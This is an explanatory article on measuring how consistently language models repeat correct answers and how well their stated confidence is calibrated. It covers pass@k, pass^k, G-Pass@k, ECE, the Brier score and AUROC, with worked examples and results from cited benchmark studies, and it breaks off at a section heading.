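# How reliably language models repeat a correct answer, and how well they judge their own ability

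## What counts as reliability, confidence and calibration

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities that it computes from the text so far. Researchers usually measure its ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, and report the share it answers correctly. That share doesn't measure whether the model would give the same answer if asked again, or whether it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and anyone relying on the answers would want to know both. Mathematics is well suited to studying these properties because a program can check a final number.

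### One problem, ten attempts

Suppose someone asks a model ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. There are 500 even numbers and 200 multiples of 5, and 100 numbers are both, so 600 are excluded and the correct answer is 400. Each reply is one attempt, which papers also call a sample, run or rollout. The model answers 400 in six attempts, 300 in three because it subtracted the multiples of 10 twice, and 600 in one.

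Its average accuracy on the problem, also called pass@1, is 6 out of 10. Its consistency, here the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer, is also 6 out of 10, and the most common answer is correct. Suppose another model answers 300 nine times and 400 once. Its consistency is 9 out of 10, but its average accuracy is 1 out of 10 and its most common answer is wrong. Anyone who judged the two models by consistency alone would prefer the worse one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement, makes the same distinction with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

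Models often give the same wrong answer consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) separately recorded consistency, average accuracy and whether the most common answer was correct, using 265,000 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with fifty attempts per question. In 77% of cases on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's attempts gave the same answer. That answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but right slightly more often. The data came from 53 participants in a university course, who did not log the exact model version. In a smaller rerun with a logged version, the larger model was again more consistent, but the two models were equally accurate.

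Four options make agreement easy, of course. On AIME, an American school competition where the answer can be any integer from 0 to 999, GPT-4.1's average agreement fell to 0.46. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, therefore offers a better test for mathematics: how often do two wrong answers to the same problem coincide? If a model gives n wrong answers, and n_a of them are the particular wrong answer a, the probability is

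C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

In the ten attempts above, three of the four wrong answers were 300, so C = (3 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 0.5. Althoubi ran two open Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, which changes only whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, reasoning raised C from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 in the larger. The models made fewer errors with reasoning on, but the remaining errors were more alike. C rose on all five benchmarks for both models, though individual comparisons were noisy and the models are small by 2026 standards.

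A popular way to make answers more reliable is to sample several attempts and keep the most common answer, which papers call self-consistency or majority voting. This helps when the wrong answers differ from one another. But *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that if the most likely answer is wrong, taking more attempts makes the vote more likely to be wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 400, and a model answers 400 in 40% of attempts and 300 in the other 60%. A single attempt is right 40% of the time, but the majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

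A model's average score on a benchmark doesn't show how consistently it solves each problem. A model that scores 60% on ten problems may solve six of them every time and never solve the other four, or it may have a 60% chance of solving each one. Measures over several attempts, such as pass@k (at least one of k attempts is correct) and pass^k (all k attempts are correct), distinguish these cases.

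### Why the attempts differ

The pieces of text that a model produces are called tokens, and each is a word or part of one. At every step the model computes a score z for each possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

The software then draws the next token at random with these probabilities, a step called sampling. T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1, the probability of the more likely one rises to 0.69 at T = 0.5 and to 0.98 at T = 0.1. A solution to a competition problem can run to thousands of tokens, each of which depends on those before it, so one different draw near the start can lead to a different method and answer.

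Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked small and medium open models each question of a general-knowledge benchmark ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question when at least nine answers matched. When the temperature was lowered from 1.0 to 0.3, Llama-3-8B-instruct, released in 2024, went from being consistent on 50% of questions to 79%, while its average accuracy rose only from 61.6% to 64.5%. The share of questions it got consistently right rose from 43% to 58%, and the share it got consistently wrong rose from 7% to 22%, mostly because answers that had varied at the higher temperature settled. The larger models in the study, with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters, were consistent on 87% to 99% of questions but still consistently wrong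 on 10% to 29%.

At temperature zero, the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt still often produces different text because of rounding. Computers store the numbers in the model's calculations with few digits, so the order of an addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the software picks, and the text diverges from there.

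Two 2025 publications disagree about why the order of additions changes between two identical requests. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues) attributes the change to how parallel operations are scheduled on the graphics processor. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published later that year, quotes this explanation and rejects it as incomplete, because the computations that produce an answer normally repeat exactly when the machine's whole input repeats. That input includes other users' requests, which the server processes together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes.

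The evidence for this second account is strong. Thinking Machines, an AI company, requested 1,000 completions of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". After the company rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 completions were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds on a test load that took 26 with the standard software.

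How much this affects a score depends on the benchmark. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. That exam has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three of them. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Computing with 32 bits per number instead of 16 removed the variation on AIME entirely. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) switched between two implementations of the same attention step, which relates each token to earlier ones. The switch changed the text of 55% of a small model's answers to grade-school problems, while accuracy differed by about 2 points. Repeated runs on an unchanged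 setup altered under 1% of answers. Changes in setup therefore affect the wording much more often than the score, at least on problems the model mostly gets right.

Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature setting, according to documentation from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models. Users can measure how stable such a model's answer is only by asking the same question repeatedly.

### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

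A model can also state its confidence, the probability that its answer is right, for example when the prompt asks for it. Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of answers given with 0.8 confidence are right. Discrimination means that right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. Overconfidence is the amount by which mean confidence exceeds average accuracy, and underconfidence is the amount by which it falls short. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so researchers report several.

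The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N the total number, and acc_b and conf_b the accuracy and mean confidence in the bin. The Brier score works answer by answer. With c_i for the confidence in answer i, and z_i equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

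Brier score = (1/N) × Σ_i (c_i − z_i)².

Lower is better for both. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, bet that the right one has the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often the bet wins. If ties count as half a win,

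AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong).

A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect separation.

For example, a model might give five answers with 0.9 confidence, of which four are right, and five with 0.6 confidence, of which two are right. Its accuracy is 6/10 = 0.60 and its mean confidence is 0.75, so its overconfidence is 0.15. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. Each group contains half of the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The squared errors add up to 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 in the first group and 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 in the second, so the Brier score is (0.85 + 1.40)/10 = 0.225. For AUROC, the 6 right and 4 wrong answers form 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and the same confidence in 10. Ties count half, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 = 0.71.

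A second model has the same six right answers but states a confidence of 0.6 every time. Its single bin has a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.6, so its ECE is exactly 0, but its stated confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn of this case in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The last column of the table shows the result of replacing the first model's figures with the accuracies its two groups actually had, 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 0.4 instead of 0.6.

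| Measure | States 0.9 or 0.6 | Always states 0.6 | Relabelled to 0.8 or 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean confidence | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

ECE ranks the model with useless confidence above the one with informative confidence. The Brier score reverses the order because it rewards discrimination as well as calibration. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The calibration part is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in the bins, which is 0.025 for the informative model. Resolution is how far the bins' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, which is 0.04 for this model. Subtracting it improves the score, since lower is better. Uncertainty is accuracy times one minus accuracy, which is 0.24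 for both models and does not depend on their confidence. The informative model's total is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. The constant model scores 0.24 because its calibration and resolution parts are both zero.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. Suppose the true chance of being right is p and the model states c. The expected score is

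p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

and this is smallest when c = p. The square is essential. With the plain distance between confidence and result, a model with a 60% chance of being right would expect an error of 0.48 if it said 0.6 and of only 0.40 if it said 1.0, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable, because the uncertainty part of the score is largest when accuracy is near one half. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench* that random guessing among four options, with a stated confidence of 0.25 each time, earns 0.1875. That is better than the 0.225 of the model above, which gets 60% right.

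ECE depends on the choice of bins. If a model gives five answers at 0.9 confidence, all correct, and five at 0.5, two of them correct, it is underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones, a pattern called the hard–easy effect. With one bin for each confidence level, its ECE is 0.1. With all ten answers in one bin, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so ECE and measured overconfidence are both zero. Small samples can instead inflate ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that states 0.9 five times cannot get exactly 90% of five answers right, so its ECE will be above zero.

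Researchers differ on which property matters more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) favours calibration, because AUROC depends only on how the confidence figures are ranked and stays the same if a model inflates them all equally. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because it ignores the scale of self-reported confidence, which is often off. The relabelled column gives some support to the second choice. Anyone with past results on similar questions can correct the scale, but relabelling that keeps the order cannot raise the AUROC. With a middling AUROC, filtering out errors also removes many correct answers. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) found that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers meant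 discarding 52% of the correct ones.

### An answer, a problem and a whole test

People who ask whether a model "knows how good it is" may be asking any of three questions, and a model that does well on one may not do well on the others.

Confidence in one answer comes after the attempt and applies only to that answer. In the ten attempts at the divisibility problem, a model with good discrimination would give high confidence to its answers of 400 and low confidence to its answers of 300, even though the problem was the same each time.

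A forecast made before attempting a problem estimates the chance of success without an answer to inspect. For the divisibility problem, the best forecast is 0.6, whether or not the next attempt succeeds. Wang and colleagues distinguish the success rate on a question from the result of a particular response, and give each half the weight in their training targets for confidence. For the divisibility problem, the target is 0.8 for each right answer and 0.3 for each wrong one. These targets still average 0.6 over the ten attempts, which matches the forecast, but they also separate right answers from wrong ones.

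A model can predict its total score accurately without knowing which answers are right. The model that always states 0.6 would predict six right answers out of ten, which is what it got, but it has no idea which six. The model that states 0.9 or 0.6 has a better idea of where its errors are, but its confidences add up to 7.5, which is too high. A prompt can also ask for the total directly, and the reply may not match the sum of the separate confidences. Judging how well a model predicts its total takes a long test or many tests. If each of ten answers independently has a 60% chance of being right, the total has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so a prediction of 7.5 against a result of 6 could be bad luck. Over 1,000 questions the standard deviation is about 15, so bad luck could not explain a prediction of 750 against a result of 600.

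## 2021 to 2024: from one success in many attempts to success in every attempt

Researchers first scored language models over many attempts because repetition helped so much. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python exercises. Each exercise comes with unit tests, which run the model's program and check its output. Codex solved 28.8% of the exercises with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each, where one passing attempt was enough. By 2024, researchers who wanted models to work with customers needed to measure the share of tasks on which every attempt succeeds.

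### At least one success in k attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. In 2019, Kulal and colleagues measured it by making k attempts at each problem and checking whether any was correct. But each problem then scores either 0 or 1, so the average can change a lot from one run to the next. To reduce this variation, Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts at each problem, for values of k up to 100, and counted the correct ones. From that count, they calculated how often k attempts picked at random from the 200 would include a correct one.

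Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. Of these groups, C(n − c, k) contain only wrong attempts, and all the others contain at least one correct attempt. For one problem, therefore,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose one attempt out of ten is correct and k = 5. Of the 252 possible groups of five attempts, 126 contain the correct one, so pass@5 is 0.5.

This estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, any given group of k fails completely with probability (1 − p)^k, so the share of groups that fail completely also averages (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues warn that replacing p with the observed success rate and reporting 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives a biased estimate. In the example it gives 0.41 instead of 0.5, because it allows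 the same wrong attempt to appear more than once in a group.

Pass@k suited code for two reasons. First, many different programs can do the same job, so running a model's program against tests is a much better check than comparing it with a reference text. Second, the tests can also be available when someone uses the model. A programmer can generate 100 programs, run the tests and keep one that passes, and generating the other 99 uses only extra computing time.

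Most of the benefit of making many attempts disappears without tests to choose between them. A version of Codex with further training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of the exercises in one attempt, and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to pick the best of 100. It solved 44.5% when they instead picked the attempt with the highest average token log-probability. Someone who asks a model a mathematics question usually has no way to check the attempts, because they don't know the answer.

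Pass@k also counts rare successes and lucky guesses. One HumanEval exercise had a success rate of one in 200 per attempt, but it would still add 0.39 to the total for pass@100. Random guessing among four options has a pass@16 of 0.99. The best settings for pass@k can also be bad for a single attempt. For a smaller Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

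### Success in all k attempts

A shop can't send each customer eight replies and have a test suite pick the best, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a model succeeds in every one of several attempts at the same task. It tests models as agents, which work through a task in steps and can call tools, such as a function that looks up or changes an order. It has 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. GPT-4 plays the customer from instructions that the agent can't see, and the agent has to follow a written company policy. At the end, a program checks that the database is in the one correct final state and that the agent gave the customer the required information.

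Their metric, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Of the C(n, k) groups of attempts, C(c, k) contain only correct ones, so for one task

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

This estimate is also unbiased, because all k attempts in any given group succeed with probability p^k. For k = 1, pass^k and pass@k both equal c/n, the average accuracy.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 8 of 10 attempts, and k = 4. The 10 attempts can form 210 different groups of four. Only two attempts were wrong, so every group has at least one correct attempt and pass@4 is 1. All four attempts are correct in 70 of the groups, so pass^4 is 70/210 = 0.333.

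Pass^k has a shortcut too. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), a blog post on agent reliability, gives the formula as (c/n)^k, which for this model is 0.8^4 = 0.41 instead of 0.333. One set of ten attempts can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because nobody knows the model's true success rate. But if the true rate is 0.8, the true pass^4 is 0.41. Over many sets of ten attempts, C(c, k)/C(n, k) would then average 0.41 and the shortcut would average 0.47. The shortcut is too high on average because the fourth power raises the estimate for lucky sets more than it lowers it for unlucky ones. The bias shrinks with more attempts. In the post's own example, with 70 successes in 100 attempts and k = 3, the shortcut gives 0.343 and the unbiased estimate is 0.339.

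GPT-4o was the best model that Yao and colleagues tested. It completed 61.2% of shop tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks on average, but its pass^8 on shop tasks was below 25%. That score was still far above the 2% expected if GPT-4o had had a 61.2% chance of completing each shop task, so it must have completed some tasks nearly every time.

Some of the variation came from the simulated customer, which ran at temperature 1 while the agent ran at temperature zero, so the customer worded the same request differently in each conversation. Pass^8 on τ-bench therefore covers changes of wording as well as plain repetition. Tests of strict accuracy over fixed paraphrases examine the effect of wording separately. The researchers also read 40 failed conversations and traced 4 of the failures to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. Such faults lower pass^k more than average accuracy, because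 one misunderstanding in eight conversations is enough to fail the task. The check can also wrongly pass an agent that made the right refund without asking for the confirmation the policy requires.

*CAST* (2026), which trains agents to use tools over long tasks, still scores them on τ-bench by pass^k. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, uses corrected versions of the shop and airline tasks.

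### Two models with the same average accuracy

Pass^k depends on how a model's successes are spread across the problems. Suppose one model has a success rate of 0.8 on every problem, and another always solves the same 80% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Measure | Success rate of 0.8 on every problem | 80% of problems always solved, 20% never |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
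| pass@4 | 0.998 | 0.80 |
| pass^4 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Chance of solving four different problems, picked at random | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Pass@4 favours the model with even success rates, and pass^4 favours the other one. These are also the two extremes. A model with average accuracy a has a pass^k somewhere between a^k, when every problem is equally hard for it, and a itself, when it solves each problem always or never. For k = 2 the relation is exact:

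pass^2 = a² + the variance of the success rates across problems.

This is 0.64 + 0 = 0.64 for the model with even success rates and 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 for the other.

The last row of the table shows a common misreading of pass^k, which measures success in all k attempts at the same task. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* describes its figure of 34.3% as the chance that an agent with 70% accuracy completes three consecutive rebooking requests. That is correct if the requests are different and drawn at random from the whole range of tasks. In that case, average accuracy alone determines the chance, and the two models in the table do equally well.

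*SEATauBench* divides pass^3 by pass@1 to separate consistency from average accuracy. The ratio is 0.64 for the model with even success rates and 1 for the other. It doesn't measure how good a model is, since a model that always solves 10% of tasks and never solves the others also gets 1. It doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy either. A model with the same success rate p on every task has a ratio of p², so a weaker model of this kind looks less consistent than a stronger one. *T1-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for agents, reports both pass@k and pass^k instead of a ratio.

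### A threshold between one success and all successes

Between one success and k successes there are intermediate requirements, such as three successes out of four. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, covered them all with G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a share τ of the k attempts is correct. A group of k attempts with exactly j correct ones takes j from the c correct attempts and k − j from the n − c wrong ones. Adding up the groups with enough correct attempts gives

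G-Pass@k at τ = Σ_j C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k),

where j runs from τk, rounded up, to k. When τ is so small that one success is enough, this is pass@k. At τ = 1 it is pass^k.

For the model with 8 correct attempts out of 10, 28 of the 210 possible groups of four contain two correct attempts, 112 contain three and 70 contain four. At τ = 0.75, at least three of the four must be correct, so G-Pass@4 is (112 + 70)/210 = 0.867. At τ = 1, all four must be correct, so it is 70/210 = 0.333, as before.

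Liu and colleagues also defined an averaged form, mG-Pass@k, over the thresholds above one half:

mG-Pass@k = (2/k) × Σ_i (G-Pass@k at τ = i/k),

where i runs from k/2 + 1 to k. For k = 4 this is the average of 0.867 and 0.333, which is 0.60. The formula works properly for even k, and the paper uses 4, 8 and 16. If k is odd, k/2 has to be rounded up and even a perfect model falls short of 1, scoring 0.8 for k = 5.

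Thresholds above one half also give a lower bound on the accuracy of majority voting, because if more than half of the attempts are correct, the most common answer must be correct. For example, the accuracy of a vote among four attempts is at least G-Pass@4 at τ = 0.75.

### Competition mathematics, December 2024

Liu and colleagues applied the metric to LiveMathBench, a benchmark they built from recent competitions and exams so that models were less likely to have seen the problems in training. The December 2024 version has 119 problems, each in English and Chinese. The problems come from China's mathematical olympiad, mock papers for China's college entrance exam, the American Mathematics Competition and the Putnam competition for university students. The researchers removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions.

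Each model made 48 attempts at each question, and the researchers calculated the results for k = 16. They recommend making at least three times as many attempts as k, because their estimates fluctuated noticeably with fewer. They also recorded greedy accuracy, the score from one attempt at temperature zero. OpenAI's o1-mini has no temperature setting, so they averaged its score over 20 attempts instead.

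| Model | Greedy accuracy (%) | At least 8 of 16 correct (%) | At least 12 of 16 correct (%) | All 16 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.0 | 18.2 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 40.3 | 36.2 | 28.9 | 19.1 |
| Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 | 41.6 | 39.4 | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 44.8 | 41.9 | 32.9 | 22.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.7 | 44.1 | 36.2 | 26.6 |
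| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 49.9 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.1 | 55.9 | 47.3 | 31.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 72.7 | 74.9 | 65.8 | 40.1 |
| o1-mini | 74.1 | 76.3 | 67.3 | 48.3 |

The best model, o1-mini, answered about three quarters of the questions correctly on average but fewer than half of them in all 16 attempts. The score of the smallest model in the table, Llama-3.1-8B, fell by four fifths when all 16 attempts had to be correct. For most models, though not o1-mini, part of the drop comes from a change of settings, since greedy accuracy uses temperature zero and the researchers ran the open models' repeated attempts at temperature 1.

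As with GPT-4o on τ-bench, the failures were concentrated on some questions. If o1-mini's chance of a correct answer had been 74.1% on every question, it would have gotten only 0.8% of them right in all 16 attempts. It evidently got a large set of questions right almost every time, while its answers to the rest varied or were always wrong.

Consistency depends heavily on difficulty. On the entrance-exam questions, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, solved 92.3% at least once in 16 attempts and 55.0% every time. On the Putnam questions, it solved 88.4% at least once but only 11.7% every time. The two sets look almost equally hard for this model when measured by pass@16. The Putnam figures are rough because that part has only 11 problems in two languages, but the 43-point difference in the all-16 score is too large to be explained by the small sample.

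Grading errors make the all-16 figures less certain than the averages. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each answer matched the correct one, and it agreed with GPT-4o on 94% to 98.7% of answers, depending on the model under test. That may be good enough for measuring average accuracy. But if a judge wrongly rejected 2% of correct answers at random, a model that always solved a problem would pass all 16 attempts only 72% of the time. Real judges probably make the same mistake on the same kind of answer, which would lower the all-16 score less, and they also accept some wrong answers, which would raise it.

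The researchers also deliberately trained Qwen2.5-7B on test questions, using various numbers of copies of 134 hard problems from MATH-500, and then tested it on the same problems. Its greedy accuracy rose with more copies, but its all-16 score was 18 to 26 points lower than its greedy accuracy, compared with 5 points lower for a version trained without the test questions. Training on the answers raised the usual score more than it improved reliability. A large gap may therefore be a sign that a model has seen a benchmark before, though the table above shows that large gaps are common anyway.

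### Does pass^k change which model looks best?

If pass^k ranked models in the same order as average accuracy, there would be little reason to run extra attempts just to compare them. *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent data on whether the rankings match. In March and April 2026, the researchers gave 16 models the 100 newest free problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each model made five attempts at each problem with a detailed prompt and five with a short one, at temperature 0.3 where that setting was available. The researchers compared the average pass rate with what they call the perfect stability rate, the share of problems solved in all five attempts, which is pass^5 measured with n = 5.

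Across the 32 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between the two rates was 0.985. The researchers point out that a high correlation is unsurprising, because both rates come from the same attempts. The models' average pass rates also ranged from about 30% to 86%, so almost any sensible score would rank them similarly. With the detailed prompt, only two of the 120 possible pairs of the 16 models are in a different order under the two rates.

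The paper stresses one of these, in which GPT-4.1 had a higher pass rate than GPT-4.1 mini (59.6% to 58.4%) but a lower stability rate (47.5% to 50.0%). This is weak evidence because the reversal depends on about three problems. A rate of 47.5% can't come from exactly 100 problems, but it fits 47 out of 99. With the short prompt, both models passed 59.2% of attempts, and GPT-4.1 had the higher stability rate, 49% to 47%.

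The other pair is more convincing. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed similar shares of attempts (53.8% and 52.8%), but Gemini solved only 36% of the problems every time, while Claude solved 43%. With the short prompt, Claude led by 14 points on stability but only 3 on pass rate.

LiveMathBench shows larger changes in the order of the models. Across the 21 models in its main results, the correlation between greedy accuracy and the all-16 score, which requires all 16 attempts to be correct, works out at about 0.93. Mistral Large and Llama-3.3-70B were about one point apart in greedy accuracy but 14 points apart on the all-16 score. The researchers ran both of these open models with the same sampling settings, so settings don't explain the difference. Sixteen attempts at temperature 1 are a harder test of consistency than five at 0.3, which is probably one reason the order changed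 more.

Even where pass rate and stability rate rank the models in the same order, the two rates differ. In the programming study, the drop from pass rate to stability rate ranged from 2.4 points for Qwen-Turbo to 17.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen-Turbo was still unreliable, since it passed only 34.4% of attempts, but it succeeded every time on nearly all the problems it solved at least once. The two models with the highest pass rate, o4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 86.2% of attempts and solved 75% of problems every time. Treating 86% as the share of these problems that either model could handle without checking would be 11 points too optimistic. The gap could be larger, because a model with a 0.9 chance of solving a problem still has a 59% chance of solving it five times in a row.

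Zhou and colleagues compared four reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, with the other models they tested. After adjusting for average pass rate, they found no systematic difference in stability. DeepSeek-R1 was about 4 points more stable than expected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking mode was about 3 points less stable. Four models are too few to establish whether reasoning at length makes models more stable.

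### Longer tasks

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong, so repeated success might fall faster than average accuracy as tasks get longer. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested this on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two agent programs, completing 23,392 attempts in total.

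With the standard agent program, average accuracy fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. The size of the drop depended heavily on the type of work. On a score that gives partial credit for finished subtasks, programming fell from 0.90 to 0.44, but document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The ranking of the models also changed. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were about equal on the shortest tasks, at 75.8% and 74.7%, but Llama led by 54.5% to 34.3% on the longest.

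The paper ranks models by average accuracy, and calls the order on short tasks the capability ranking and the order on the longest tasks the reliability ranking. It also defines a curve of pass^k against task length, but the tables in its main text give average accuracy and partial credit. These tables show that results on short tasks are a poor guide to results on long ones, but they don't show that repeated success falls faster than average success.

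Another of the paper's measures, the variance amplification factor, adds little information beyond average accuracy. It is the variance of success rates across long tasks divided by the variance across short ones. The four strongest models had the highest values, between 2.37 and 2.60, and the paper interprets a high value as a sign of capability. But the largest variance possible at average accuracy a is a(1 − a), which grows as accuracy falls from 90% towards 50%. The ratio of this maximum for long tasks to the maximum for short ones is 2.24 for DeepSeek V3, compared with a reported factor of 2.49, and 1.26 for Qwen3 32B, the same as the reported factor. A strong model has a high factor mostly because its accuracy is near 100% on short tasks and drops on long ones.

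Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster than it would if every step carried the same independent risk. They treat a long task as four short ones, which predicts a success rate of 0.758^4 = 33.0% for Qwen3 30B, and they observed 22.2%. But by the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than predicted, including DeepSeek V3 with 84.8% against a prediction of 74.5%. On medium tasks, which the paper treats as two short ones, six of the ten did worse than predicted.

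Their explanation, that one error makes further errors more likely, also has a logical problem. Suppose a task has two steps and the agent gets each right 90% of the time. It completes 81% of tasks if the errors are independent, and 90% if they always occur together. For a fixed error rate per step, then, clustered errors make complete success more likely. A faster decline than predicted would instead suggest that individual steps are harder in longer tasks.

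### Which metric fits which use

Average accuracy is the right measure when many people each make a single, different request. A helpdesk whose model answers 80% of requests correctly should expect 200 failures in 1,000 requests, whether the model fails at random or always on the same kinds of request, so pass^k can't improve the forecast.

Pass^k is useful when the same task recurs, such as a standard refund or a calculation that a program runs every night. If a company's model always fails on the same fifth of its tasks, the company can find those tasks by testing and give them to staff. If the model instead has a 20% chance of failing on every task, testing can't identify which tasks to give to staff, so someone has to check all the work. Average accuracy is the same in both cases. The main benefit of pass^k is that it distinguishes them, even when it barely changes the ranking of models.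 The number of successes on each task is more useful still, because it also shows which tasks to give to staff.

Pass@k is a suitable measure when attempts can be checked easily and reliably before anyone relies on them. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong attempts, pass@k overstates how often the user will get a correct answer. A checker would be worth building where pass@k is much higher than pass^k, because the model can solve those problems but doesn't do so every time.

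The choice of k should also depend on how the model will be used. With k = 100, a task that the model gets right 99% of the time contributes only 0.37 to pass^k. That low score is appropriate if one failure in a hundred runs would be a disaster, but misleading if someone can rerun the task. A threshold below 1 suits uses where a few failures are acceptable. Google DeepMind's November 2026 test applies k = 4 to families of questions.

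Pass^k scores are comparable only at the same settings, because lowering the temperature can, as Pinhanez and colleagues found, raise consistency much more than accuracy. Zhou and colleagues similarly warn that the high stability rate of o4-mini, whose temperature users can't set, may partly reflect less random sampling.

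## 2022 to 2024: getting a confidence figure out of a model

All the metrics in the previous section require the correct answers. Someone who asks a model a new question doesn't have them, so researchers looked for a figure that comes from the model alone and predicts whether its answer is right. Between 2022 and 2024 they tested three main sources: the probability the model assigns to the word "true" when asked about its own answer, the confidence it states in words or numbers, and the agreement among its repeated attempts at the same question.

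### The probability of "true"

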